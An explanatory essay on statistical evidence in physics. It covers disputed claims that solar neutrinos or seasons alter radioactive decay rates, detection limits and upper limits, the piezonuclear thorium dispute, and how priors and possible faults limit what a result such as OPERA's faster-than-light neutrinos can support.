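Silicon-32 emits electrons with a wide range of energies. They cross a few millimetres of air to reach the detector, which doesn't count those that arrive with too little energy. If the air becomes denser, more electrons fall below the threshold and the count drops. Chlorine-36 emits electrons with a different range of energies, so the change affects its count differently and doesn't fully cancel in the ratio. The Brookhaven team estimated that a temperature change of 2°F, or a rise in humidity from 30% to 80%, would shift the ratio by one standard deviation. They recorded conditions in the room only during the last five months.

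*On the interpretation of annual oscillations in 32Si and 36Cl* (Pommé, Pelczar and colleagues, 2021) compares the counts with records from a weather station 22 km away. Changes in the dew point, a measure of moisture in the air, accounted for 38% of the variation in the silicon counts, compared with 24% for the neutrino flow, so weather is the better match, but not decisively. For chlorine-36 data from Ohio State University, weather accounted for 80%, but only after the researchers had shifted three stretches of data separately and raised the deviations to the power of −2.5, which gave them enough freedom to make many seasonal curves fit well.

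The weather explanation is weaker for some other data. In *Air humidity and annual oscillations in 90Sr/90Y and 60Co decay rate measurements*, Pommé, Pelczar and Kajan (2022) examined results that Alexander Parkhomov had attributed to slow cosmic neutrinos. His strontium-90 counts tended to fall as humidity rose, but with a lag of up to 55 days, possibly because the sand around his source absorbed moisture and released it slowly. No weather record convincingly matched his cobalt-60 counts, and the three researchers acknowledged that they had not shown humidity to be the cause.

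### Lindstrom's gold experiments

Lindstrom tested the neutrino idea himself, with Fischbach and Jenkins among his co-authors. Gold-198 has a half-life of about 2.7 days and emits antineutrinos, the antimatter counterparts of neutrinos, as it decays. The antineutrinos pass through more gold when leaving a small sphere than when leaving a thin foil of the same mass. If they influence decay, the half-life should differ between the two shapes.

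*Study of the dependence of 198Au half-life on source geometry* (Lindstrom, Fischbach and colleagues, 2010) reports two comparisons from the first experiment, with foil-to-sphere ratios of 0.9968 ± 0.0014 and 0.9999 ± 0.0007. The first ratio is 2.3 standard errors from 1. With only the first 63 hours of data, the first comparison agreed with 1 but the second was 2.6 standard errors away. The team left open whether the half-life depends on source geometry and planned a more sensitive test.

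In the second experiment, reported in *Absence of a self-induced decay effect in 198Au* (2011), Lindstrom, Fischbach and colleagues replaced the foil with a thin wire and roughly doubled the activity. They measured half-lives of 64.255 ± 0.007 hours for the sphere and 64.298 ± 0.007 hours for the wire. Taken literally, these differ by more than four standard errors, enough to suggest a real effect, but the team described the result as compatible with no effect.

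The readings scattered around the fitted decay curve about twice as much as random counting would explain, and the paper states, "It is evident that not all sources of uncertainty are accounted for." Increasing the standard errors to match the scatter, as the authors suggest, reduces the difference between the two half-lives to 2.3 standard errors. Both half-lives were also about 0.5% (roughly 0.3 hours) below the accepted value, a gap more than 40 times the printed uncertainty. The extra scatter explains only a small part of that gap. The team suspected that the detector had responded imperfectly to the very high count rates. Such an error affects the sphere and the wire in similar ways, so the ratio of their half-lives is more reliable than either half-life alone.

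Analysis choices can also change a result. One group reported that cooling gold-198 to 12 K lengthened its half-life from 2.706 ± 0.019 to 2.802 ± 0.020 days. Fortak, Kunz and colleagues (2010), in *The 198Au beta-half-life in the metal Au revisited*, found no such change. They also noticed that if they didn't subtract the background first, the half-life they calculated depended heavily on which part of the spectrum they treated as background.

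Seven measurements of gold-198's half-life, taken at different points in the Earth's orbit, tested the seasonal claim more directly (*Do radioactive half-lives vary with the Earth-to-Sun distance?*, 2011). They agreed to within 7 parts in 100,000, while the claimed variation was up to 79 parts in 100,000.

### The test in fourteen laboratories

Pommé, Stroh and colleagues (2016), in *Evidence against solar influence on nuclear decay constants*, collected more than 60 series of measurements, some spanning four decades, from 14 laboratories. They removed the expected decay from each series, averaged what remained by time of year, and fitted an annual wave. The wave's amplitude (its height above the average) was between 0.0006% and 0.008% in the most stable series, compared with 0.083% in the German radium data behind the original claim.

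Those data also showed signs of an instrumental cause. The fitted wave peaked around 2 February, about a month after the Earth's closest approach to the Sun. After the PTB changed the electrometer, which reads the current from the detector, the amplitude fell to 0.016% and the peak moved to about 20 September.

The clearest evidence came from a Belgian laboratory that had used eight detectors of the same type to measure a source containing both americium-241 and europium-152, which decay in different ways. The table shows each detector's annual amplitude in per cent. The standard uncertainties are mostly 0.02 to 0.03, but larger for detector 27.

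| Detector | Americium-241 | Europium-152 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.024 | 0.006 |
| 26 | 0.002 | 0.027 |
| 11 | 0.055 | 0.048 |
| 16 | 0.079 | 0.062 |
| 25 | 0.079 | 0.080 |
| 10 | 0.115 | 0.094 |
| 27 | 0.095 | 0.155 |
| 13 | 0.167 | 0.161 |

The amplitude depends mainly on the detector and is similar for both nuclides. If the Sun were changing europium's decay, all eight detectors should show about the same amplitude for europium.

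Before running their test, Pommé and colleagues removed outliers, sudden jumps, and drifts lasting more than a year, so it can't rule out slow changes in decay rates. They did not test silicon-32. They found that the early radium cycle matched later seasonal changes in radon in the laboratory's air, but did not prove that radon caused it. They showed that the cycles differ between instruments, but did not identify the cause in each one.

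### The proponents' replies

Fischbach and his colleagues have answered the negative results mainly by arguing that some nuclides are less sensitive than others. The plutonium-238 power source on the Cassini spacecraft showed no change as it travelled from Venus's orbit to Saturn's. They replied that plutonium-238 does not undergo beta decay, the kind that neutrinos might plausibly affect, and that beta-decaying nuclides would take a very long time to build up from its decay products. This was a reasonable answer in 2008, but the later 14-laboratory test included several beta emitters, such as strontium-90 and caesium-137. The 2011 gold paper likewise suggests that gold may be less sensitive, and adds that other kinds of solar neutrino could still be responsible.

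In 2016, Fischbach, Peter Sturrock and Jeffrey Scargle also reported faster cycles, of 11 and 12.5 a year in the Brookhaven data and of 9.5 and 12.5 a year in counts from a Japanese neutrino detector. They attributed the shared cycle to the rotation of a layer inside the Sun. Hamish Robertson, a physicist at the University of Washington, objected in Physics World's *Do solar neutrinos affect nuclear decay on Earth?* (2016) that anyone who keeps fitting fluctuations to one natural phenomenon after another will eventually reach a spectacular conclusion. One match among several cycles is weak evidence, especially when nobody predicted its frequency.

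*Anomalies in Radioactive Decay Rates* (2020), a bibliography that Fischbach helped to compile, lists experiments on both sides and describes both groups as well done. It repeats the argument that nuclides respond differently, but concedes that no quantitative theory predicts which will respond or by how much. Without such a theory, anyone can use the argument to explain away a negative result for any nuclide. But differences between nuclides can't explain why the decay rate of europium-152 appears to vary in one Belgian detector and hardly at all in another.

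## What does "not detected" mean?

A laboratory that looks for a substance and sees no clear sign of it usually reports "not detected". The substance may still be there in an amount too small to stand out from the background. To use the result, a reader needs to know how much the laboratory could have missed. In the 1960s, chemists had no agreed way to state that amount.

Lloyd Currie took eight common definitions of the "detection limit" from the literature and applied them to the ten-minute run of the radiation counter from the first section, with 200 background counts and an efficiency of 10%. According to NIST's account of his 1968 paper, the largest result was nearly 1000 times the smallest. Some authors used the term for the smallest amount they could detect, and others for the smallest amount they could measure well. By Currie's formulas, those two amounts differ by a factor of only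 about four in this example, so this difference in meaning doesn't explain most of the disagreement. Several of the definitions had a faulty statistical justification or none.

### Currie's three levels

Currie defined a critical level, a detection limit and a determination limit. Each depends on a level of risk or precision that somebody has to choose.

Suppose the operator counts a sample for ten minutes, counts an empty holder for another ten, and subtracts. Currie called these paired observations. If the sample is inert, both counts average 200, and each has a standard deviation of √200, or 14.1. Their difference averages zero, with a standard deviation of √(200 + 200) = 20. An inert sample will therefore often give a net count of 10 or 20, and just as often −10 or −20.

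The operator first chooses how often to accept a false detection. Currie used 5%. On a bell curve, 5% of results lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the average, so

critical level = 1.645 × 20 ≈ 33 net counts

The operator reports a signal if the net count is above 33, and "not detected" otherwise.

Now suppose the sample is radioactive enough to add exactly 33 counts on average. Its net counts scatter evenly around 33, so half of them fall below the critical level and the operator misses the signal half the time. To miss it only 5% of the time, the true signal S has to be 1.645 standard deviations above 33. The signal also adds some scatter of its own, which raises the standard deviation to √(400 + S):

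S = 33 + 1.645 × √(400 + S)

The solution is about 68.5 net counts, and this is the detection limit.

The determination limit depends on the precision the operator chooses. Currie required a standard error of 10% of the signal, so the signal S must satisfy S = 10 × √(400 + S), which gives 256 net counts.

The operator converts net counts into activity by dividing by the ten-minute counting time and the 10% efficiency. Ten times 0.10 is 1, so in this example the number of net counts equals the number of decays a minute. A becquerel is one decay a second.

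| | Net counts | Activity in becquerels |
|---|---|---|
| Critical level | 33 | 0.55 |
| Detection limit | 68.5 | 1.14 |
| Determination limit | 256 | 4.3 |

Currie also printed a table of short formulas, which still appears in textbooks. For paired observations, the formulas put the three levels at 2.33, 4.65 and 14.1 times the standard deviation of the background, which gives 33, 66 and 199 here. They ignore the scatter that the signal adds, which hardly matters for the first two levels but makes the third much too low.

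If the operator already knows the background well from many hours of counting, the standard deviation of the net count is only 14.1, and the three levels fall to 23, 49 and 200. The sample in the first section gave 230 counts, 30 more than the background, so it is a "detection" by this standard but "not detected" by the paired one.

The critical level is used to judge a result, whereas the detection limit describes in advance what the method can detect. People often confuse the two and compare a result with the detection limit. If the detection limit is 68.5 net counts, an operator who reports only results above it will miss half of the samples whose true signal is 68.5.

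International bodies adopted Currie's scheme in the 1990s, but rival formulas kept appearing. ASTM, a standards organisation, still describes the detection limit as controversial, with different programmes requiring laboratories to use different versions.

### What zero counts permit

Some detectors have practically no background, so a single count is evidence of a signal. But a run with no counts doesn't show that the source is inactive. If the expected number of counts is 3, the chance of seeing none is e⁻³, or 5%. Zero counts rule out an expected count above 3 with 95% confidence, but not a smaller one. (Currie's 1968 formula gives 2.71 because it approximates the distribution of counts. He published the exact value, 3.00, in 1972.) With ten minutes of counting at 10% efficiency, 3 counts correspond to 3 decays a minute, so a source with more than 4,000 decays a day could still produce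 no counts. The same reasoning applies to neutron searches in cold fusion cells and to AI tests that find nothing.

The figure of 3 is an upper limit, the largest true value compatible with the data. Unlike a detection limit, an upper limit depends on what the operator observed. For the counter with paired observations, a simple 95% upper limit is the net count plus 1.645 standard errors.

| Sample count | Background count | Net count | 95% upper limit |
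|---|---|---|---|
| 230 | 200 | 30 | 64 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 33 |
| 180 | 200 | −20 | 12 |
| 160 | 200 | −40 | −9 |

Many laboratories would print "less than 68.5" for all four samples. This is safe, but it hides the differences between them. The result in the last row is impossible, since no source can have negative activity. This calculation gives an upper limit below zero for about one inert sample in twenty.

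### The case against detection limits

Blaauw (2016) argues in *Detection limits should be a thing of the past in gamma-ray spectrometry* that laboratories should always report the measured value and its uncertainty, even when the value is negative. Gamma-ray spectrometry identifies an element by the energies of the gamma rays it emits, which form peaks on top of a smooth background called the continuum. Software usually searches for peaks and reports only those that exceed a threshold. If it finds no scandium peak, the laboratory reports a detection limit for scandium instead of a concentration.

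"Not detected" results leave gaps in the large tables of elements and samples that epidemiologists and environmental scientists use. They can drop the element, drop the sample, or fill the gap with a substitute such as a third of the critical level. Blaauw considers the substitute dangerous because the critical level depends on the height of the continuum, which comes from other elements in the sample. If scandium is not detected, a sample that contains more of those other elements gets a higher substitute value for scandium. The scientist may then find a correlation between scandium and the other elements that has nothing to do with how much scandium the samples contain.

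The alternative is simple because the position and shape of each peak are already known. The software fits a peak at the known energy, whether or not one is visible, and must allow its area to be negative. If the element is absent, half of the results will be negative, and the average of many results will approach zero.

Blaauw tried this on 91 empty plastic capsules. No scandium reading was precise enough to count as a detection, and about a third were negative. Yet the average of all 91 was 1.9 ± 0.6 picograms (trillionths of a gram), about three standard errors above zero, so the capsules probably do contain a trace of scandium. A peak search would have given "not detected" for all 91. Averaging only the 60 positive readings gave 3.1 ± 0.7. Blaauw points out that the difference between the two averages is not statistically significant, but leaving out negative readings can only raise an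 average.

American Laboratory's *Statistics in Analytical Chemistry*, a series for working chemists, likewise recommends reporting every result with its uncertainty. It criticizes laboratories for calculating detection limits by various, often unrelated methods, and for sometimes not telling the customer which method they used.

The usual reply is that people need a detection limit before they have a result to report. Currie, in *Detection and Quantification Capabilities and the Evaluation of Low-Level Data*, calls such limits "vital for planning experiments". For example, someone who needs to find 1 becquerel in a sample can see from the table of Currie's levels that ten minutes with this counter is not quite enough. MARLAP's *Detection and Quantification Capabilities* (2004), part of a manual that several US agencies wrote for radioactivity laboratories, also treats detection capability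 as a property of the measurement process.

Blaauw answers that a laboratory can tell its customer what uncertainty to expect at any given concentration, and he keeps the determination limit for the same purpose. This would work for planning, because the customer can calculate the detection limit from the expected uncertainty. With both risks at 5%, the detection limit is about 3.3 times the standard error of a measurement on an inert sample, plus a small correction for counting.

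The disagreement is about yes-or-no answers. Blaauw holds that the answer to "is this element present?" is always yes, and that the measurement only determines how much. This is reasonable for scandium in plastic, but not for a new kind of nuclear reaction, which may not exist. Blaauw also suggests using the value and its uncertainty to calculate the probability that a concentration is above a legal limit. That calculation needs a prior, and the bell curve he uses amounts to a flat prior that allows negative concentrations.

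### Choosing between a limit and an interval

Physicists tend to publish an upper limit when they see nothing and a two-sided interval when they see something. Feldman and Cousins (1998), in *A Unified Approach to the Classical Statistical Analysis of Small Signals*, showed that choosing the type of interval this way makes the stated confidence level wrong.

Suppose the counter's standard error is fixed at 20 net counts, to keep the arithmetic simple. The operator publishes a 90% upper limit (the net count plus 26) if the net count is below 60, and a 90% interval (the net count plus or minus 33) otherwise. If the true signal is 40 counts, the upper limit is too low whenever the net count is below about 14, which happens 10% of the time. The interval misses 40 whenever the net count is above 73, which happens another 5% of the time. The operator is therefore wrong in 15% of experiments but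 claims an error rate of 10%.

Feldman and Cousins call this "flip-flopping". With this rule, coverage is 85% for all true signals between about 27 and 86 counts. Either procedure would have the right coverage if the operator chose it before looking at the data.

Their remedy is a single procedure for both situations. For each possible true signal, the physicist lists the outcomes that count as compatible with it, stopping when their combined probability reaches 90%. The published interval consists of every possible true signal whose list includes the observed outcome. Neyman's original method does the same but doesn't specify the order in which outcomes are added to the list. Feldman and Cousins rank them by a likelihood ratio, which is the outcome's probability under the signal in question divided by its probability under the best-fitting non-negative signal.

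In their example, the expected background is 3 counts and the signal in question is 0.5.

| Counts observed | Probability if the signal is 0.5 | Probability under the best-fitting signal | Ratio | On the list? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.030 | 0.050 | 0.607 | yes |
| 1 | 0.106 | 0.149 | 0.708 | yes |
| 2 | 0.185 | 0.224 | 0.826 | yes |
| 3 | 0.216 | 0.224 | 0.963 | yes |
| 4 | 0.189 | 0.195 | 0.966 | yes |
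| 5 | 0.132 | 0.175 | 0.753 | yes |
| 6 | 0.077 | 0.161 | 0.480 | yes |
| 7 | 0.039 | 0.149 | 0.259 | no |

A count of zero has a probability of only 3% if the signal is 0.5, so the standard methods leave it off the list. But its probability is at most 5% whatever the signal is, so a count of zero is poor evidence against a signal of 0.5. Ranking by the ratio keeps it on the list, and the published interval is never empty or entirely below zero.

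The procedure also switches from a limit to an interval without any decision by the physicist. With a background of 3, five counts give a 90% interval from 0 to 6.99, which is in effect an upper limit, and six counts give 0.15 to 8.47. However, the limit is looser when the result is close to zero. In the example with the counter, a net count of zero gives a 90% upper limit of 33 instead of 26.

Some physicists dislike that an experiment can get a stricter upper limit by recording fewer events than its expected background. If two experiments both record no events, the one with no expected background gets an upper limit of 2.44 and the one with an expected background of 3 gets 1.08, so the noisier detector appears to have done better. *Recent Results on Neutrino Oscillations* calls this a drawback because the strict limit comes from a shortage of background events rather than from sensitivity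 to small signals.

*Practical Statistics for Particle Physics* (2019) replies that the comparison is unfair because a noisy experiment seldom records so few events. Feldman and Cousins add that the critics are misreading a confidence interval as a statement about which signals are probable. Both replies are correct, but the critics still have a point. If the detector recorded nothing, it recorded no background events, and how many it might have recorded is irrelevant to the signal. A Bayesian calculation with a flat prior gives a limit of 2.3 in both experiments.

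Feldman and Cousins partly addressed this complaint. When an experiment records fewer events than expected, they want its authors to publish a "sensitivity" alongside the upper limit. This is the average upper limit that identical experiments would obtain if there were no signal. For 2 events with an expected background of 3.5, the upper limit is 2.7 and the sensitivity is 4.6, so readers can tell that luck made the limit stricter. Feldman and Cousins also ask authors to publish the number of events, the expected background and the factor that converts events into the physical quantity, so that readers can do a different calculation.

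### Does ultrasound destroy thorium?

Cardone, Mignani and Petrucci (2007) reported in *Speeding-up Thorium decay* that ultrasound makes thorium-228 disappear 10,000 times faster than it normally decays. This claim, one of three that Lindstrom criticised for neglecting prior probability, rests on six marks in total on plastic plates. *Physics Letters A* published the work in 2009 as "Piezonuclear decay of thorium".

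The team prepared 12 solutions of thorium-228 in water. They treated eight with ultrasound for 90 minutes and kept the other four for reference. Ultrasound causes cavitation, the formation and violent collapse of bubbles. Each vessel had a plate of CR39, a plastic in which alpha particles from decaying thorium leave tracks. The team counted three tracks on the four reference plates and three on the eight plates from the treated solutions. That is half as many per plate, and they concluded that half the thorium had gone. Thorium-228 normally takes 1.9 years to halve, about 10,000 times longer than 90 minutes.

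If ultrasound did nothing, each track had a one-in-three chance of appearing on a reference plate, because four of the 12 plates were reference plates. Three or more of the six tracks would then appear on reference plates about 32% of the time. To keep the rate of false detections below 5%, the team would have needed at least five of the six on reference plates. Even if ultrasound did halve the thorium, only 11% of experiments with six tracks would pass that test. An experiment with the same proportion of reference plates would need about 90 tracks to detect a halving 95% of the time.

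The likelihood ratio is just as weak. An even split of the six tracks is about 1.4 times as probable if the thorium halved as it is if nothing happened.

Ericsson, Pomp and colleagues raised this problem in *Comments on "Piezonuclear decay of thorium" by F. Cardone et. al* (2009), using a t-test, a standard test for a difference between two averages. The p-value was 0.26, meaning that chance alone would produce a difference at least this large in about a quarter of such experiments. They later acknowledged that a t-test might not be the best tool for so few tracks, but the simpler calculation leads to the same conclusion.

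Cardone and colleagues' second line of evidence came from a mass spectrometer, which found 0.020, 0.012 and 0.026 parts per billion of thorium in three reference solutions, and 0.016, 0.004 and 0.006 in three treated ones. The averages differ by a factor of 2.1. Each measurement and each average has an uncertainty of ±0.01. Ericsson and colleagues treated the ±0.01 on each average as a standard error and got a ratio of 2.1 ± 2.6, which is easily compatible with 1.

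The ±0.01 is ambiguous. The paper reports one treated solution both as 57 ± 1 counts a second and as 0.004 ± 0.01 parts per billion, so its uncertainty is 2% in counts and 250% in concentration. Ericsson and colleagues later took the ±0.01 to describe how closely the team could reproduce a concentration when preparing the solutions. In that case the spectrometer readings may be quite precise, but they don't show what the ultrasound did, because the solutions started with anything from 0.01 to 0.03 parts per billion and the paper gives no measurements of individual solutions before treatment. It also gives figures for only six of the 12 solutions, though it says the others showed the same halving.

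### The authors' replies

Cardone, Mignani and Petrucci (2009) corrected some of the criticism in *Reply to the "Comment on 'Piezonuclear decay of Thorium'"*. Ericsson and colleagues had objected that alpha particles can't pass through glass to a plate "underneath the vessel", and the team explained that the plates were inside, on the bottom. They also said, correctly, that their solutions were about a tenth as radioactive as the critics had assumed. In a quarter of a litre, 0.03 parts per billion of thorium-228 undergoes about 200,000 decays a second, not 2 million.

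Their statistical defence is weaker. They reported p-values of 0.062 for "concentrations" and 0.065 for "counts", and called these very near the usual 5%. Ericsson, Pomp and colleagues (2009), in *Piezonuclear reactions – do they really exist?*, tried to reproduce the 0.065 from the tracks and could not. The "counts" seem to have been the mass spectrometer's counts per second. A t-test on those six readings gives 0.065, and one on the six concentrations gives 0.062. But both values are one-sided, testing only for a decrease in thorium, although the reply calls the test two-tailed. The two-sided values are about 0.13 and 0.12. Both the one-sided and two-sided tests also assume that the two groups of solutions started with the same average concentration, apart from random variation.

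The team said that they had not aimed for a precise statistical analysis, and that readers should judge the result together with earlier experiments on piezonuclear reactions. In effect, they were asking for a more favourable prior. Some of that earlier work concerned neutrons from crushed granite. In *Remarks on "Piezonuclear neutrons from fracturing of inert solids"*, Comoretto and Prevedelli (2012) found that two series of neutron measurements from this work included fractional counts and scatter that was far from random.

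Ericsson and colleagues suggested looking for extra gamma rays during the treatment. The team answered that piezonuclear reactions do not emit gamma rays and that the test was therefore invalid. But the remaining thorium would still produce its usual gamma rays through its decay products, as Ericsson and colleagues pointed out, so comparing treated and untreated solutions could show whether any thorium had disappeared.

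More seriously, according to Ericsson and colleagues, a photograph in the reply was an exact copy of one in the original paper. The original team had presented the photograph in the paper as a plate from a treated thorium solution, but in the reply they said it showed a plate they had exposed with pure water to check the background.

The physicist Ludwik Kowalski suggested that the missing thorium had simply stuck to the walls of the vessel. Cardone, Mignani and Petrucci (2009), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Piezonuclear decay of thorium'"*, called this a legitimate hypothesis, but believed that currents in the liquid had kept thorium off the walls. They left the question to future investigations. The group's review, *Piezonuclear Reactions* (2010), said the same argument about currents had rebutted the objection, but reported no test.

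The reply to Kowalski also shows that the team handled the two sets of plates differently. They removed the reference plates after 90 minutes, but left the others in the solution for another 90 minutes after the ultrasound stopped, so that thorium could settle. They counted only "star-shaped" tracks, which form when several decays in the thorium chain happen at the same spot. The number of these tracks therefore depends on how much thorium settles on the plate, which ultrasound could affect by stirring the liquid.

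### The Canadian test

Ford, Gerbier-Violleau and Vázquez-Jáuregui (2009), in *Measurement of the thorium-228 activity in solutions cavitated by ultrasonic sound*, tested the claim at Laurentian University in Canada. They used much stronger thorium signals and measured three of their solutions before and after 90 minutes of ultrasound. The most active gave 16.4 ± 1.8 counts a second before and 16.5 ± 1.9 after. A halving would have reduced the rate to 8.2.

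The comparison is more precise than those uncertainties suggest. Fifteen minutes at 16.4 counts a second gives nearly 15,000 counts, with a random error of less than 1%. Most of the ±1.8 comes from the counter's efficiency, and this error affects both measurements equally if they were made on the same channel.

However, a loss of thorium might not have shown up in the before-and-after figures alone. The counter registers bismuth-212, which thorium-228 produces by way of radium-224. Radium-224 has a half-life of 3.6 days, so if ultrasound removed only the thorium, the radium already in the solution would keep the count almost unchanged for the first few hours. Ford and colleagues continued to measure the samples over the following weeks and saw no change. These later measurements could have revealed missing thorium, but the paper gives no figures for them.

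In *Remarks on the cavitation of Thorium-228*, Cardone, Mignani and Petrucci (2010) objected that the Canadians had used different equipment. The Canadians had placed sealed plastic pots in an ultrasonic cleaning bath at 44 kHz, whereas the original team had dipped a vibrating rod into an open vessel at 20 kHz. Cardone and colleagues argued that no cavitation could occur inside a sealed pot. They also said they had never claimed faster radioactive decay, only that thorium turned into something they had not identified. They called their original title "unfortunate".

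Ford and colleagues had anticipated the objection about frequency. An effect of this size at 20 kHz that vanished at 44 kHz would need an extremely sharp resonance, and they thought it unlikely that the first team had found one by chance. They did not report checking whether bubbles formed inside the pots, so the objection about cavitation remains unanswered. That objection limits what the Canadian result rules out, but it doesn't make six tracks on 12 plates stronger evidence that thorium disappeared.

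## How do prior assumptions change what a result supports?

The rule from the first section shows how little a more favourable prior would have helped Cardone and colleagues with their six tracks:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The tracks have a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, so they would change a reader's estimate only slightly. A reader who started at 50% would end at 58%, and one who started at 1 in 10,000 would end at 1.4 in 10,000.

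Strong evidence can still leave a claim improbable if its prior probability is low enough. Suppose an experiment produces data that are 1,000 times more probable if an effect is real than if it isn't, and the reader's prior probability that it is real is 1 in 10,000. The prior odds are 1 to 9,999, so the posterior odds are 1,000 to 9,999, or a probability of about 9%. Among 10,000 such claims, one would be true and produce the data. Chance would produce the same data for about ten of the 9,999 false claims, so only about one in 11 of the claims with such data would be true.

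### The ceiling set by possible faults

That calculation allows for a real effect or chance, but not for an unnoticed fault, such as a loose cable or a programming mistake. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a fault that would produce the same data as a real effect. Among the 10,000 experiments, one has a real effect, 100 have the fault, and chance produces the data in about ten of the rest. The effect is real in one of the roughly 111 experiments that produce the data, or about 0.9%.

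| Likelihood ratio, real effect against chance | Probability of a real effect, ignoring faults | Probability of a real effect, with a 1% chance of a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 0.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 99% | 0.99% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 99.999% | 0.99% |

Collecting more data makes chance a worse explanation, so the values in the middle column rise. But the data are as probable with the fault as with a real effect, so the odds between those two stay at 100 to 1 however small the statistical error becomes. With a 1% chance of such a fault, the experiment can multiply the odds of a real effect by at most about 100.

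The ceiling is higher for a claim that predicts a specific result than for one that would fit any result. A fault could shift a result by almost any amount, so it is unlikely to match a specific prediction. If a theory predicts an effect of a particular size, and only one fault in 20 would produce that size, the relevant chance of a fault drops from 1% to 0.05%. The same prior could then rise to about 17%.

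Repeating the experiment helps only if the second version doesn't share the fault. If two laboratories with separate equipment each have a 1% chance of a fault that would produce this result, the chance that both have one is 1 in 10,000. That equals the prior for a real effect, so the probability that the effect is real rises to about 50%, and a third independent success would raise it to 99%. But if half of each laboratory's 1% comes from a shared component, no number of repetitions with that component can raise the probability above about 2%.

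### Telepathy

The physicist E. T. Jaynes worked through a case like this in *Queer uses for probability theory*, a chapter of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science* (2003). The section *Mrs Stewart's telepathic powers* reports that a woman in a famous series of telepathy experiments was right 25.36% of the time, when random guessing would give 20%. Her series was very long, and even over 10,000 guesses an excess of that size would be more than 13 standard errors, so chance is not a serious explanation.

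Jaynes nevertheless wrote that this kind of experiment could never convince him. He gave telepathy a nonzero probability, but he thought several other explanations were more probable to begin with, and the data ruled none of them out. He called these explanations "deception", which covers inadvertent reporting errors as well as fraud, as Ricochet's *ESP and the Other Guy's Zombie Army* explains. More impressive scores would only have strengthened his belief in deception. Similarly, in the example above, the probability of a fault rises from about 9% to 90% as the likelihood ratio goes from 10 to 1,000.

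This could become an excuse for rejecting any unwelcome result. A sceptic can avoid that by naming an experiment that would distinguish between the explanations, such as a telepathy test run by outsiders who hold the only copy of the answers. Sceptics who can't think of any such experiment are treating the probability as zero, even if they write down a higher number.

Jaynes's chapter also discusses a 1950 suggestion by the statistician I. J. Good to measure how strongly someone believes something by running Bayes' rule backwards. If a person would need a likelihood ratio of a million to reach even odds, their prior was about one in a million. The method can mislead if the person also worries that the test might be faulty, because they may have a prior above zero even if no score would convince them.

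### How probable is a fault?

Jaynes was much less suspicious of ordinary laboratories. He claimed that a reported experiment turns out to be wrong only about once in a decade, a claim the statistician Andrew Gelman (2017) quotes with amazement in *ed jaynes outta control*. It is hard to believe, given that Bailey's 41,000 measurements disagreed far more often than their uncertainties allowed.

*Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008; published in the *Journal of Risk Research* in 2010) collected rough rates of retraction and error. Journals had retracted about 6 in 100,000 biomedical papers, but a statistical model suggested that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff make dosing errors in about 1% to 2% of cases, even though patients' lives may depend on the arithmetic. In a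 sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying.

These rates measure different things, and none is the chance of a fault that would produce one particular result. Most rounding errors change nothing important, and many serious mistakes never lead to a retraction. Still, given these figures, a 1% chance of a serious flaw does not seem excessive.

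Ord and colleagues were concerned with catastrophes that experts consider extremely improbable. An expert's calculation gives the risk on the assumption that the calculation is sound, so the full risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

In an example from Ord and colleagues, an expert's argument puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They allow a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. Together, these add one in a million to the risk, so the total is about a thousand times the expert's figure. To estimate the chance of a flaw, they suggest separately estimating the chances that the underlying theory is adequate, that the model built on it is adequate, and that the calculations are correct. If those chances are 99.9%, 99% and 98%, the argument has about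 a 3% chance of being flawed.

Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the expert's figure is too high, but they point out that a figure of one in a billion leaves almost no room for the true risk to be lower. They also argue that a risk can be shown to be small even though any argument might be flawed, because a second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are wrong, just as a second laboratory does.

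Nobody knows how to estimate the probability of catastrophe if the argument is flawed, which is the harder problem. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses the fear that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, might create a dangerous black hole. The physicist Michelangelo Mangano had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No argument is reliable enough to justify a number that small, but this doesn't make the collider dangerous. The total probability of disaster is still tiny if disaster would be almost as improbable with the argument flawed.

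### Neutrinos faster than light

In September 2011, physicists on the OPERA experiment reported that neutrinos seemed to travel faster than light. CERN had sent the neutrinos from Geneva through 730 km of rock to a detector under the Gran Sasso mountain in Italy. Adam, Agafonova and colleagues (2011), in *Measurement of the neutrino velocity with the OPERA detector in the CNGS beam*, used 16,111 detected neutrinos to measure the journey time. Light would take about 2.4 milliseconds, and the neutrinos arrived 60.7 nanoseconds sooner than that, with a statistical uncertainty of 6.9 nanoseconds and a systematic uncertainty of 7.4 nanoseconds.

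The combined uncertainty was 10.1 nanoseconds, so the result was six standard uncertainties above zero. If the errors followed a bell curve of that width, they would produce an excess this large about once in a billion experiments. The team had listed 12 sources of systematic error, the largest of which contributed 5 nanoseconds. They allowed 1 nanosecond for the 8.3 km optical fibre that carried the time signal from the surface to the detector. They had measured the fibre's delay in two ways and got the same result.

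A supernova observed in 1987 had already given physicists good evidence against the claim. The arrival times of its light and neutrinos showed that their speeds differed by less than 2 parts in a billion, whereas OPERA's excess was 25 parts in a million. With an excess that large, the supernova's neutrinos would have arrived about four years before its light.

The comparison was inconclusive, because the supernova's neutrinos had less than a thousandth of the energy of OPERA's, and the excess speed might have depended on energy. Adam and colleagues divided some of their neutrinos into two groups by energy. The group averaging 14 gigaelectronvolts arrived 53 ± 19 nanoseconds early, and the group averaging 43 gigaelectronvolts arrived 67 ± 18 nanoseconds early. Chance could explain the difference, but the test was too imprecise to rule out a moderate dependence on energy. An earlier experiment,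 MINOS, had also found an excess speed, of 51 ± 29 parts in a million, but that was less than two standard errors from zero.

If the claim has a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 and there is a 1% chance of a timing fault that would imitate the effect, a result of six standard uncertainties would raise the claim's probability to just under 1%. A physicist who took the supernova as a guide would have started with a much lower prior.

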